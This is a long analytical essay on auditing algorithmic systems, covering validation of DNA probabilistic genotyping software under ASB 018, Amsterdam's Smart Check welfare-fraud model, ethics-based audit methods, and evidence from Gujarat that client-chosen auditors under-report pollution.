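In 2009 the National Academy of Sciences reported serious weaknesses in American forensic science and called for standards. The American Academy of Forensic Sciences (AAFS) later set up the AAFS Standards Board to write them. The board's *Standard for Validation of Probabilistic Genotyping Systems* (2020), known as ASB 018, covers tests by the software's developer and further tests by each laboratory that plans to use it. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* examined the laboratories' tests, which are a form of internal audit.

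According to the standard's foreword, these tests give the laboratory's customers the results they need to have confidence in the evidence. AAFS's *Factsheet for ANSI/ASB Standard 018* specifies that the tests should establish the range of DNA profiles the program can handle effectively.

That range can determine whether a court admits the evidence. In *United States v. Ortiz* (2024), prosecutors wanted to use results from STRmix, one of the two leading programs, to link the defendant to a gun. The analyst had counted five contributors. According to Criminal Legal News, the defence expert Dan Krane showed good reasons to think there were at least six, more than the validation covered, and the court excluded the evidence.

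Compliance with the standard can also help prosecutors. In *United States v. Anderson*, Judge Matthew Brann (2023) counted the software's compliance with ASB 018 and another set of guidelines in favour of admitting such evidence. Under ASB 018, the laboratory's own DNA technical leader approves the proof of compliance, but a judge may reasonably take compliance to mean that the laboratory has found the software's limits.

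### Five reports that could pass

*Compliant But Unsatisfactory* covers all five reports on probabilistic genotyping in the only central public collection its researchers knew of. Two came from New York City's Office of Chief Medical Examiner, and one each from the Colorado Bureau of Investigation, the Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office and the Maryland State Police. They run to more than 280 pages, date from 2016 to 2024 and all concern versions of STRmix. About a hundred such reports probably exist, since 91 US laboratories were using STRmix by March 2025.

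The researchers listed every requirement with the word "shall" that applied to a laboratory's own tests, 16 in all. They gave each one the most lenient interpretation they could and looked for a passage in each report that satisfied it. On this reading, five of the 16 demanded nothing beyond the existence of a validation report. The others often demanded little more:

| Requirement | Least that would satisfy it | What some laboratories did |
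|---|---|---|
| "Address" precision, or how much the ratio varies between runs on the same data | Some discussion of repeated runs | Maryland used one four-person sample. Palm Beach relied partly on tests of an older version |
| Perform "sufficient studies" of variability | Two samples that capture one source of variation | Maryland measured error rates on 17 five-person mixtures, New York (2021) on 40. Neither explained why that was enough |
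| Evaluate the inputs that users choose | One experiment that changes one input | Palm Beach and Maryland measured error rates using the true number of contributors, which analysts never know in real cases |
| Include compromised DNA | One sample described as "challenging" | New York (2016) degraded a single one-person sample and checked the ratio only for the true contributor |
| Choose samples to suit the software's intended use | A statement that the samples were suitable | No laboratory stated the range of samples it intended to analyse |

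A test with few samples can easily miss a rare fault. If a fault affects one in ten five-person mixtures, the chance that it never appears in 17 samples is 0.9¹⁷, or about 17%. With 40 samples, the chance falls to about 1.5%.

The laboratories also avoided calling errors failures. In Maryland's tests, up to 1.3% of results for non-contributors were false positives, and up to 16% of results for contributors were false negatives. The laboratory concluded that the software had performed "as expected", although it had not stated in advance what it expected. New York's 2016 report described false positives as "not a failure of STRmix". Its 2021 report claimed that trained analysts would notice and correct certain wrong results, but the laboratory had not tested this. The Home Office offered much the same reassurance about officers who check face searches.

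Some laboratories did adopt a safeguard by treating weak ratios, such as those between 0.001 and 1,000, as inconclusive. This should prevent many false matches from reaching a jury, but it does not help when the software gives an innocent person a very high ratio. That can happen if the person shares many variants with a real contributor, as relatives do.

The laboratories also appear not to have done all the testing themselves. A memo in the Colorado report states that ESR, the New Zealand institute that helped develop STRmix, supplied the summary and data files. ASB 018 does not clearly forbid this, so developers can end up doing part of a laboratory's check on their own product.

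Only the Maryland report in the study claims to comply with ASB 018, and three of the others are older than the standard. Real assessors might also interpret the requirements more strictly than the researchers did. Two of the five researchers, Krane and Nathaniel Adams, often testify as expert witnesses, though anyone can check their quotations against the reports. The study gives good evidence of what the standard's wording permits, but not of how many laboratories test their software badly.

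ASB 018 seems to have required little change from laboratories. Four of the five laboratory reports either predate the standard or do not mention it, and all four could still pass. Similarly, the Texas Forensic Science Commission's *OSAC Registry Standard Details* shows that the state laboratory in Austin moved from partial to full adoption in May 2025. The provisions it had not yet adopted concerned documentation and sign-off, not the tests themselves.

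### One clause and a test that meets it

Clause 4.1.5 requires a laboratory's studies to "consider the effect of overestimating and underestimating the number of contributors". Suppose a laboratory mixes DNA from three people and analyzes the sample three times, with the number of contributors set to two, three and then four. For one of the three people, the likelihood ratios are 0.1, 40,000 and 9,000. The laboratory reports that undercounting wrongly counted as evidence against a real contributor and that overcounting weakened the evidence for that person. This meets the clause because the laboratory has considered the effect of both mistakes.

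This test does not measure how often the laboratory's analysts miscount. Miscounts can be common, as in New York's 2021 report, where analysts undercounted the contributors in 25 of 40 five-person samples and some of the software's false negatives occurred in undercounted samples. Orrick's ruling cites a 2018 study with a similar figure, 64%. The test also does not show whether a miscount could implicate an innocent person, since the laboratory compared the sample only with someone who had contributed to it, and it does not establish when a mixture is too complicated to analyse.

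A more useful test would have analysts count the contributors in many mixtures without knowing the true number. The laboratory would then run the software with their counts, comparing each mixture with the DNA profiles of both real contributors and people who had not contributed. If the error rate for five-person mixtures exceeded a maximum set beforehand, the laboratory would stop using the software on such mixtures.

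The AAFS Standards Board's published replies to comments on the draft show how the clause came to be worded so loosely. Reviewers had asked the board to specify which miscounts laboratories must test. It agreed to add miscounting to the clause but did not specify the tests. In a second round, a reviewer asked the board to change "should" to "shall", and it did. This made the clause mandatory, but the only requirement is to "consider" the effect.

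### The case for discretion

One reviewer had warned that laboratories could meet the draft standard with "wholly inadequate" studies. The board replied that it could not act on a comment without specifics. That was a fair procedural answer, but the five reports suggest that the reviewer was right.

The board had better reasons for refusing to set a minimum number of samples. Laboratories use different DNA tests and settings and receive different kinds of evidence. A laboratory that never intends to interpret four-person mixtures may need to test only a few of them, while one that interprets them every week needs to test many. With a fixed minimum, the first laboratory could have to run unnecessary tests, and the second could justify stopping too early.

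Detailed rules can also favour one product. SWGDAM's *Internal Validation of Fully Continuous Probabilistic Genotyping Systems Module*, a draft from a working group that advises the FBI, is much more detailed than ASB 018. Under the draft, laboratories should choose data that challenge the software, including samples that may be unsuitable for it. Cybergenetics (2025), the maker of STRmix's main rival, TrueAllele, objected that the draft concentrated on issues specific to one product.

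Even a loose standard has some value. ASB 018 requires laboratories to keep a record of their tests, which a defence expert can criticise. AAFS also describes the standard as a minimum, and laboratories are free to do more.

*Compliant But Unsatisfactory* proposes changes that would leave laboratories much of this discretion. They could still choose which samples to analyse and what error rate to accept, but they would have to write both down in a form that the results could contradict. The paper also recommends that standards name who must do each task, replace words such as "address" and "consider" with minimum activities, and spell out the preliminary steps. It suggests that people from outside the laboratories help draft the standards, especially defence lawyers, who have the most reason to look for loopholes.

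This seems the right compromise, because it deals with the board's objection to fixed numbers and still lets outsiders tell when a laboratory has failed its own test. It could be adopted in the next revision of ASB 018. NIST's *OSAC Standards Bulletin* (2025) announced that work on the revision had begun, but it was not on NIST's list of drafts open for public comment in late November 2026.

### What the source code revealed

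Better tests would still not show what happens if someone changes the software afterwards. Reviewers of ASB 018 asked for the defence to have access to source code, but the board refused, partly on the grounds that a laboratory can validate the software without it. A dispute in New York shows why a defendant might need the code.

Before New York City's laboratory adopted STRmix, it used its own program, the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), in about 1,350 criminal cases between 2011 and 2017. For years the laboratory refused to let defence experts examine the code, even if a court ordered them to keep it confidential. According to an account published by CSAFE, a forensic statistics centre, defence lawyers compared FST with a program of their own. The two often agreed, but when they did not, the lawyers could not tell which was wrong. In 2016 a federal judge, Valerie Caproni, ordered the laboratory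 to hand over the code.

Adams, who reviewed the software for the defence, found a function that the laboratory had never disclosed. FST calculated a ratio for each location on the DNA and multiplied the ratios together. The undisclosed function discarded a location if the frequencies of the variants found there added up to 97% or more in any of four reference populations. Suppose the ratios at three locations are 10, 20 and 0.01. Their product is 2, which is "limited" support for the prosecution. If the software drops the third location, the product is 200, or "strong" support, and the defendant cannot tell from the report what was dropped.

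A state commission had approved FST based on a validation study. The laboratory added the function in 2011, after that study, and did not tell the commission. Matthews and colleagues, including Adams and Krane, later ran the program with and without the function and found that it affected 104 of the 439 mixtures (23.7%) in the laboratory's validation study.

The harm to innocent people is less clear. Matthews and colleagues compared 40 affected mixtures with 700 people who had not contributed to them. They concluded that the function skewed results towards implicating non-contributors. In five of the 28,000 comparisons, it turned a result that had not favoured the prosecution into one that did. However, about as many changed in the other direction, and their tables show 23 false inclusions both with and without the function. Nine of these were at least "moderate" in strength with the function,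 compared with five without it. The average effect may therefore be small, but a defendant whose result changed would have had no way of knowing.

ASB 018 now requires laboratories to evaluate software changes that may affect results, but a laboratory that decides to run no new tests only has to document its reasons. New York's laboratory thought it had a good reason. Its assistant director said in a sworn statement in 2017 that the change "did not affect the methodology of the program".

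## Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model and the auditing of moral quality

People in Amsterdam disagreed about the purpose of the city's welfare-fraud model, whereas crime laboratories and their critics agree that DNA software should identify the right person and argue about how to test it. From 2019 the city developed the model, called Smart Check, to select welfare applications for investigation. The city tested it for bias, paid for an outside review, and ended the project when a live pilot went badly. A council representing welfare recipients had asked the city to stop 20 months earlier, for reasons that better test results would not have addressed.

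### The aim and the model

Most of what the public knows about Smart Check comes from a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, the Dutch newspaper Trouw and the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports. The main account is Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a copy of MIT Technology Review's article. The technical analysis is in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The city gave the reporters its code and ran their tests on personal data that it could not legally release.

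Dutch officials had good reason to be careful. The national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits, and nearly 35,000 parents were falsely accused over six years. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads every welfare application and passes suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city wanted to replace the caseworker's first screening with a model, Smart Check, in order to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. It projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

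The city chose an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that lets people see how much each fact about an applicant raised or lowered the score. Smart Check used 15 facts, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. It left out gender, nationality and age, as well as likely stand-ins for ethnicity such as postcodes. Any application that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

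The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations. City staff had labelled more than half of them as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city admitted that the labels were partly subjective, so the model could have learned the staff's prejudices along with their expertise.

### Choosing which errors to equalise

The city then had to decide what would count as fair treatment. These are the results for the first version of the model:

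| Measure | Dutch citizens | Other applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of applicants who needed no investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The first three measures suggest bias against people without Dutch citizenship, while the last suggests bias against Dutch citizens, because a larger share of the Dutch citizens flagged had done nothing to warrant it. Both can be true because staff had judged that a larger share of non-Dutch applicants needed investigating (on these figures, about 60%, compared with 47% of Dutch applicants). When groups differ in this way, a model that makes mistakes generally cannot equalise all four measures.

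Amsterdam chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. The aim is reasonable, but the measure can hide unequal treatment of honest people. Suppose two groups each have 100 applicants, and the model wrongly flags 16 in each. The groups are equal by the city's measure. But if 80 people in the first group and 40 in the second needed no investigation, an honest person's risk of being wrongly flagged is 20% in the first group and 40% in the second.

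The city tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff reinvestigated the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were about 30% more likely than Dutch citizens to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Men were 14% more likely than women to be wrongly flagged.

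To correct the bias by nationality, the team reweighted the training data. Among past cases that had needed investigation, it gave non-Western applicants less weight and Western applicants more, and it did the reverse among cases that had not needed investigation. This made the two groups look more alike in the data the model learned from. The reweighting nearly eliminated the gap between Western and non-Western applicants on the city's measure, but it widened the gap in wrongful flags between full-time parents and other applicants. The city tried to correct only the bias by nationality.

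### The objection to the purpose

The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte each reviewed the project and approved it. The Participation Council, whose 15 members included benefit recipients and advocates, opposed it. City staff first presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021, and the council's comments led the city to use fewer variables and to drop age. But the council still objected after three meetings, and in March 2022 it wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". It added that using the algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

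On that figure, the software would score 970 honest applicants to find 30 dishonest ones. The city could answer that caseworkers already read all 1,000 applications, and that it was looking for mistakes as well as fraud. This is a good answer to the complaint about checking everyone, but it does less to justify judging an applicant by how people with similar records behaved. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, made that objection too. He said the city had used every tool that experts in responsible AI recommend but still continued with "something that is fundamentally a bad idea". He thought it could instead have built an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

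Officials had a strong reply to the charge of bias, because the city had tested its own caseworkers and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias nobody had systematically tried to correct. Anyone who rejects the model because it discriminates should also object to the caseworkers' decisions.

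Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, told the reporters that the council had always said the existing system discriminated. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with the rising cost of living, the duty to report every change in circumstances, and officials' distrust of people on welfare. Comparing the model with caseworkers is therefore a reply to people who would prefer to keep the old system, but it doesn't address objections to the suspicion behind both systems.

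Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the whole council would ever have supported the project, because there was "too much emotion" about the benefits system. He may have been right, but his point does not answer the council's argument. The short description of Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) credits the council with "valuable input" but leaves out that the council asked the city to stop.

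### The pilot and the decision to stop

The City of Amsterdam stated in the government's public register of algorithms that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice on almost all sensitive characteristics, and was better than staff at choosing applications to investigate. Both statements were based on tests done before the model had affected anyone.

The city then ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the model. This test ran from April to July 2023 according to the register, and from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. This time women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely than others, the reverse of the first test. The model also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation.

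Part of the failure probably came from the cut-off of 0.56, which was too low for ordinary applicants because the model had learned from data in which more than half of the cases deserved investigation. A higher cut-off would have reduced the number of investigations, but the low cut-off does not obviously explain why the bias changed direction. With so few applications, some of the 22% difference could be due to chance. The comparison with caseworkers is also uncertain, because the two accounts differ on whether caseworkers screened the same applications during the pilot.

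De Koning's team wanted about 12 more months to improve the model, but in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with so much bias. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The city went back to relying on caseworkers and promised a report on their biases, which it has postponed several times. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called the outcome "a bit like no decision".

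Amsterdam did better than many organisations by testing a system in real use, publishing unusual detail and accepting a bad result. But the city stopped the pilot because of the error rates. If the pilot had gone well, the city would probably have continued, even though the Participation Council's objection would have been just as strong. Elisabeth IJmker, a city council member, learned of the project only in the month the pilot was due to start. She said the question of what kind of profiling is justified is political or ethical, "something you cannot put into a checkbox". The dispute has continued nationally. In May 2026 a Dutch commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, according to NL Times (2026).

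### Auditing a company against its own principles

Some auditors have tried to examine ethical questions directly. *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (Mökander, Morley and colleagues, 2021) describes one approach, a structured process for checking whether an organisation's past or present conduct is consistent with moral principles. The most detailed account of this process in practice is *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (Mökander and Floridi, 2022), which draws on 12 months of observing the drug company AstraZeneca as it prepared for and underwent such an audit.

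In November 2020, after more than six months of consultation, AstraZeneca's board committed the company to AI that was private and secure, explainable and transparent, fair, accountable, human-centric and socially beneficial. Staff then had to decide which systems these principles covered. They excluded a routine statistical test in data analysis but included automated tests that assign patients to different arms of a clinical trial. They also sorted systems into low, medium and high risk, so that riskier ones would get more scrutiny.

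An outside firm carried out the audit in late 2021, reviewing how the company governed AI and then examining selected projects in depth by reading documents and interviewing staff. The auditors preferred open questions, such as what evidence could show that a system was fair, to a yes-or-no checklist. Nobody tested a model, which led one employee to say, "I don't see what this has to do with AI?" The audit took 14 weeks and about 2,000 hours.

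The auditors also had trouble examining everything the principles covered. AstraZeneca had no full inventory of its AI systems, so the auditors depended on its business areas to choose projects for review. When an outside supplier had trained a system, neither the company nor the auditors could fully inspect the training data.

The audit had its main effect before the auditors arrived. Managers who knew about it explained the principles to their teams, and business areas set up procedures to show that they followed the principles. Mökander and Floridi do not report that AstraZeneca changed or stopped any system because of the audit, and they deliberately did not measure its effects on the systems. The paper discloses that AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctorate. The study is good evidence that a large company can carry out such an audit, but not that its AI became more ethical.

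This method lets auditors question a system's purpose, since AstraZeneca's principles require clear benefits to people and society. But the company wrote the principles, and the results were meant for its own decision-makers. Mökander, Sheth and colleagues (2024), some of them AstraZeneca staff, argue in *Challenges and Best Practices in Corporate AI Governance* that ethical measures should mainly provoke debate about design choices and should not determine whether a system is "ethical". On that view, a company should use the audit to improve decisions and should not present it as moral approval.

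### Z-Inspection

Z-Inspection depends less on the organisation's own principles. Academics and other volunteers developed it to assess particular AI systems, and they take no money from the systems' owners. Vetter, Amann and colleagues (2023), in *Lessons Learned from Assessing Trustworthy AI in Practice*, describe how it works:

1. **Setting up.** The team finds out who requested the assessment, what will happen to the results and whether anyone has a conflict of interest. It ideally has 10 to 20 members, including specialists in the relevant field, engineers, lawyers and ethicists.
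2. **Building scenarios.** The system's owners explain it, and the team works out who would use it, on whom and in what setting. The team asks for evidence for each claim, because owners tend to control the story of how a system will affect people.
3. **Finding tensions.** Small groups with similar backgrounds list problems separately. They look for values that conflict, such as accuracy and fairness, or convenience and dignity.
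4. **Mapping.** The team links each problem to one or more of seven requirements in the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines, such as human oversight, privacy and accountability.
5. **Resolving.** The team decides what kind of conflict each one is. If the owners cannot avoid giving something up, they should say openly what they are sacrificing. If the obstacle is technical, more data or testing may help. Sometimes a third option satisfies both values.

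Software in Copenhagen analyses emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest, which dispatchers recognise about 75% of the time. *To explain or not to explain?* considers whether the output of software like this needs to be explained. A dispatcher may distrust an unexplained warning, but a model that is easier to explain might miss more cases.

The method produces a list of problems and non-binding recommendations. One project assessed a tool meant to explain an AI system's skin cancer predictions to dermatologists. Experts on the assessment team disagreed, and their debate led the developers to refine the tool's main goal. But Vetter and colleagues call getting owners to act on recommendations an open problem. *Getting Ready for the EU AI Act in Healthcare* (2025) credits the process with improving alignment with ethical principles and increasing trust, but it cites work led by Roberto Zicari,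 one of the method's developers.

Teams have also used the method outside hospitals. Van Vledder, Vetter and colleagues report on a Dutch government pilot that used it to assess a model for mapping heathland from satellite images. *Co-design for Trustworthy AI* (2026) applies the method to a tool that uses genetic data to predict type 2 diabetes.

Assessors using Z-Inspection can ask whether AI is the right answer to a problem at all, which Vetter and colleagues call the central question for every AI system. Their list of roles includes a representative of the people affected, but their sample team of 15 has two representatives for the system's owners, one for its users and none for the people affected. Such a team could easily lack a welfare recipient and so miss the objection that mattered most in Amsterdam.

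### A matrix of groups and concerns

Cathy O'Neil founded ORCAA, a consultancy that audited HireVue. In a statement to the US Senate, she wrote that an audit begins with the question "For whom could this fail?" and that auditors talk directly to those people. They record the answers in an "ethical matrix", with a row for each group and a column for each concern. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Auditing Algorithmic Risk* includes the system's builders and users among the groups and gives a subgroup with distinct concerns its own row. The original article in MIT Sloan Management Review traces the matrix to the bioethicist Ben Mepham.

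A matrix for Smart Check might begin like this:

| Group | Wrongful investigation | Money | Respect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest applicants | Home visits and demands for bank records | Late payments | The city treats them as suspects |
| Honest applicants with children | More frequent wrongful flags | Late payments that also affect children | Officials question their family life |
| Applicants who made a mistake | An investigation may be justified | Early correction may prevent debt | The city may mistake an error for fraud |
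| Caseworkers | Time wasted on groundless cases | Possible job losses | Less room for their own judgement |
| Other residents | Public money wasted | Savings if the model works | Confidence that the city is fair |

The next step is to turn the entries into problems an auditor can look for. A paper by ORCAA for the OECD suggests writing sentences that begin "It would be a problem if". For Smart Check, one could be "It would be a problem if honest parents were investigated more often than other honest applicants." The city had not tested for that, and the reporters found that the model was more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children.

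The matrix would have put the Participation Council's concerns next to the city's projected savings. ORCAA's interviews at HireVue suggest that such conversations can lead to changes, since HireVue corrected the unequal rates of human scoring they uncovered. But even with the "respect" column filled in, the city would still have to decide how much weight to give it, and whether €2.4 million a year would justify treating honest people as suspects.

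### Why a pass does not show that a system is acceptable

The difficulty that these methods share can be set out as an argument:

1. An audit compares a system or practice with a stated standard.
2. Whether a system is morally acceptable depends partly on whether its purpose is justified.
3. People do not agree on a standard for which purposes are justified.
4. Therefore, passing an audit does not by itself show that a system is morally acceptable.

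Z-Inspection teams look for problems without a fixed list, but they end by comparing what they found with the EU's requirements, so their method doesn't refute the first premise. An open discussion with no standard can produce good advice, but not a test that a system could pass.

Officials might reject the second premise by arguing that politicians decide on purposes and auditors check how well staff carry them out. That division of labour is sensible, but it supports the conclusion, because an audit that leaves the purpose to politicians cannot show that the purpose is justified. For the same reason, more accurate software does not satisfy people who object to police face searches as such.

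The third premise needs the most care. People disagree about whether public bodies should profile welfare applicants, although some other purposes are so clearly wrong that nearly everyone rejects them. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit that has worked for government ministries, would allow such profiling under strict conditions. Amnesty International thinks public bodies should not use AI for such decisions at all. The same system could therefore pass an audit by Algorithm Audit's standard and fail one by Amnesty's. One of the organisations may be right, but nobody could tell which from the certificate alone.

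A system that fails a reasonable test may be unacceptable whatever its purpose, as Smart Check's pilot suggests, but passing is not enough to make a system acceptable. In *Saving Face*, Raji and colleagues similarly argue that a test of facial recognition can justify halting its deployment but cannot on its own justify going ahead. They recommend that auditors start by questioning what the product is for.

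### A monstrous system that passes

*A Mulching Proposal* (Keyes, Hutson and Durbin, 2019) tests the argument with a satire. An imaginary company, Logan-Nolan Industries, turns elderly people into food. Its algorithm finds people over 60 with few social connections, and drones collect them. The paper solemnly reviews the system for fairness, accountability and transparency, three standards then popular among researchers.

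The review finds that the algorithm selects 44.6% of white men who are not transgender but only 3.2% of white transgender women. The company gathers data on 3,000 more people and retrains the model, which now selects between 41.2% and 56.9% of every group. The rate for white men is still 44.6%, so the system has become fairer by killing many more people in the other groups. A strict auditor could still fail it under the four-fifths rule and ask for more data, because the lowest survival rate of any group is only 0.73 times the highest.

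For accountability, each victim gets ten seconds to object and can then speak to a human operator. Relatives have 30 days to appeal, and if they win, the company offers them another elderly person at a discount. For transparency, the drone lists the variables behind the decision, and a website lets the public try the model on themselves. The company also promises not to sue outside auditors.

The paper then presents the obvious criticism that this kind of review treats moral problems as faults in data and deployment and ignores whether murdering the elderly is wrong in principle. Oddly, Mökander and Floridi cite the paper without comment among the auditing procedures that others have developed.

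The satire shows that a system can pass these three tests and still be monstrous. It gives weaker support to the premise that people disagree about purposes, because nearly everyone agrees that murder is wrong. An auditor could add "the system must not kill people" to the standard, and Logan-Nolan's system would fail. The EU guidelines behind Z-Inspection already include the prevention of harm. Cases like Smart Check are harder, because any rule that excluded the system would be controversial.

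Another way to deal with disagreement is to let each community set its own standard. *Slurry-as-a-Service* (Hong, Eiger and colleagues, 2026), a sequel with two of the same authors, attacks this solution by targeting pluralistic alignment, the attempt to make AI systems reflect the values of different groups. In the paper, a fictional company learns which people each of 32 communities would most like to kill, matches those preferences closely and certifies its models as "aligned". The victims' own objections hardly count. In a serious note, Hong and colleagues say that they do not consider all alignment work evil, but doubt that treating values as a technical problem is enough. The same worry applies to a vote in Amsterdam, since a majority of residents might accept intrusive checks on a minority who need welfare.

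### What an auditor can still do

An auditor can state and defend a standard even if others disagree with it. An auditor of Smart Check could have proposed, for example, that a city may profile welfare applicants only if it has tried less intrusive ways to reduce errors and the expected benefit to applicants outweighs the harm of wrongful investigations. Someone who rejects this standard can say which part is wrong. The ethical review in Allegheny County at least gave the tool's accuracy as its main reason for supporting it, so later researchers could provide evidence against that claim. The conclusion of such an audit holds only if the standard is right, but it is still more informative than a bias score.

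Measurements also help with this. The Participation Council's claim that the model was disproportionate depended partly on how many people would be wrongly investigated and how much fraud the model would find. *Auditing of AI* (2024), a review of the field, likewise cites research in which broad ethical assessments and narrow bias tests depend on each other.

An auditor can also examine how the organisation reached its decision, by checking whether it gave reasons, answered objections and kept the option to stop. Amsterdam would do well on the last criterion, because it began with a limited pilot, watched for bias and poor performance, and gave up the model despite the money it had spent. It also documented why it wanted the model. It did worse at answering objections. The city changed some variables in response to the Participation Council, but the accounts of the project contain no reasoned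 reply to the charge that profiling was disproportionate. City councillors heard about the pilot too late to have much say.

Such checks can become another formality. Logan-Nolan gave reasons and heard appeals, and a city could answer every letter politely without taking any of them seriously. The auditor therefore has to judge whether the answers are good, which again requires a moral standard that others may dispute. But the auditor can publish that judgement with any remaining objections. In Amsterdam, city councillors would then have received the Participation Council's letter alongside the bias figures while they could still decide whether the pilot should begin.

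## Who chooses and pays the auditor: Indian factories and European platforms

Amsterdam paid Deloitte to review its welfare model, and pymetrics paid the academics who inspected its code. In New York, the employer or the software vendor normally pays for the bias audit. An auditor who wants more work from a client has a reason to please it, but none of these cases shows how much this affects what auditors report. Measuring the effect requires comparing many similar audits, with the client choosing and paying the auditor in only some of them. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) did this with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

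### The experiment in Gujarat

Since 1996, factories in Gujarat that could cause serious pollution have had to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, samples the factory's smoke and wastewater, and reports to the state regulator. The rules included several safeguards that people now propose for audits of algorithms. Audit teams needed scientific qualifications and a new certificate every two years. A firm could audit the same factory for no more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

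Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but the full set of samples and laboratory tests would have cost about 40,000 rupees at a textile factory, the most common type in the study, so many auditors were presumably skipping measurements. The regulator thought the reports were too inaccurate to act on. Factory owners had gone to court to abolish the audits, arguing that the regulator did not follow up on them, but they lost.

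Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on an experiment with 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. In 2009 and 2010, 240 of the factories went on hiring their own auditors. The other 233, chosen at random, came under new rules:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
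3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat ones. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also repeated readings at some of the factories that had hired their own auditors, so the two systems could be compared directly.

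| | Factory hired the auditor | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings that fell just under the limit (75% to 100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat particulate readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings for all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 28.8% | 5.4% |

When factories hired the auditors, they reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the small particles in boiler smoke. The repeat readings showed that 59% did. Auditors tended to invent readings slightly below the limit, perhaps because the regulator was unlikely to scrutinize them.

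The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems, and the same firm reported higher pollution at the factories it had been assigned than at those that had hired it. More honest firms joining the experiment therefore can't explain the improvement.

About six months after the last audits, pollution was also lower at factories under the new rules than in the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and there was no significant change in air pollution. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the difference. Capping the top 1% of readings lowers the estimate to 0.11, which is still statistically significant.

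With more honest audits, the share of pollution readings within the legal limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. Duflo and colleagues think this is because of how the regulator punished factories. It threatened closure or cut off the electricity in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. The dirtiest factories had the most to fear from an accurate report and made the largest reductions, while factories slightly over the limit had little reason to change even when their audits were honest.

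The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it cannot show which of them mattered most. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when auditors began to earn more for accuracy, which suggests that the bonus helped. But all the assigned auditors became eligible for it at the same time, so this evidence is weaker than the main comparison. The new rules also did little to reach the factories, about three in ten each year, that filed no audit. The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period the people repeating the readings might have started to collude with the auditors.

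The researchers put the cost of the new system at about $1,300 per factory, including what factories spent on reducing pollution, and the benefits at about $7,300. They call these figures, which depend on strong assumptions about the harm from pollution, far from definitive.

### Roads, suppliers and car inspections

Another well-known experiment, *Monitoring Corruption* (2007) by the economist Benjamin Olken, changed how often audits took place in more than 600 road projects in Indonesian villages. Such projects normally had about a 4% chance of a government audit. Olken arranged for officials to tell randomly chosen villages that an audit was certain, then had engineers estimate what each road had actually cost. The gap between reported and estimated spending was about eight percentage points smaller in the villages told to expect an audit. Encouraging more villagers to monitor the project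 had little effect on average.

The study shows that the prospect of an audit can change behaviour, and that official auditors may achieve more than unpaid local people asked to keep watch. Its auditors worked for the government, so it does not show what happens when the audited party pays.

Studies of other industries provide more evidence on conflicts of interest. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) collects this research for lessons on designing audits of algorithms. One study of nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers to large companies found that auditors were more lenient with suppliers they had inspected before. Another found that factory audits of working conditions by the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers missed major violations, partly because managers had screened the information and the workers' interviews in advance.

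Car inspections have similar problems. Drivers who can choose where to have their emissions tested tend to avoid stations that have failed them, and stations that can sell drivers other services pass more cars that should fail. In financial auditing, firms hoping to sell a client consulting services tend to do worse audits.

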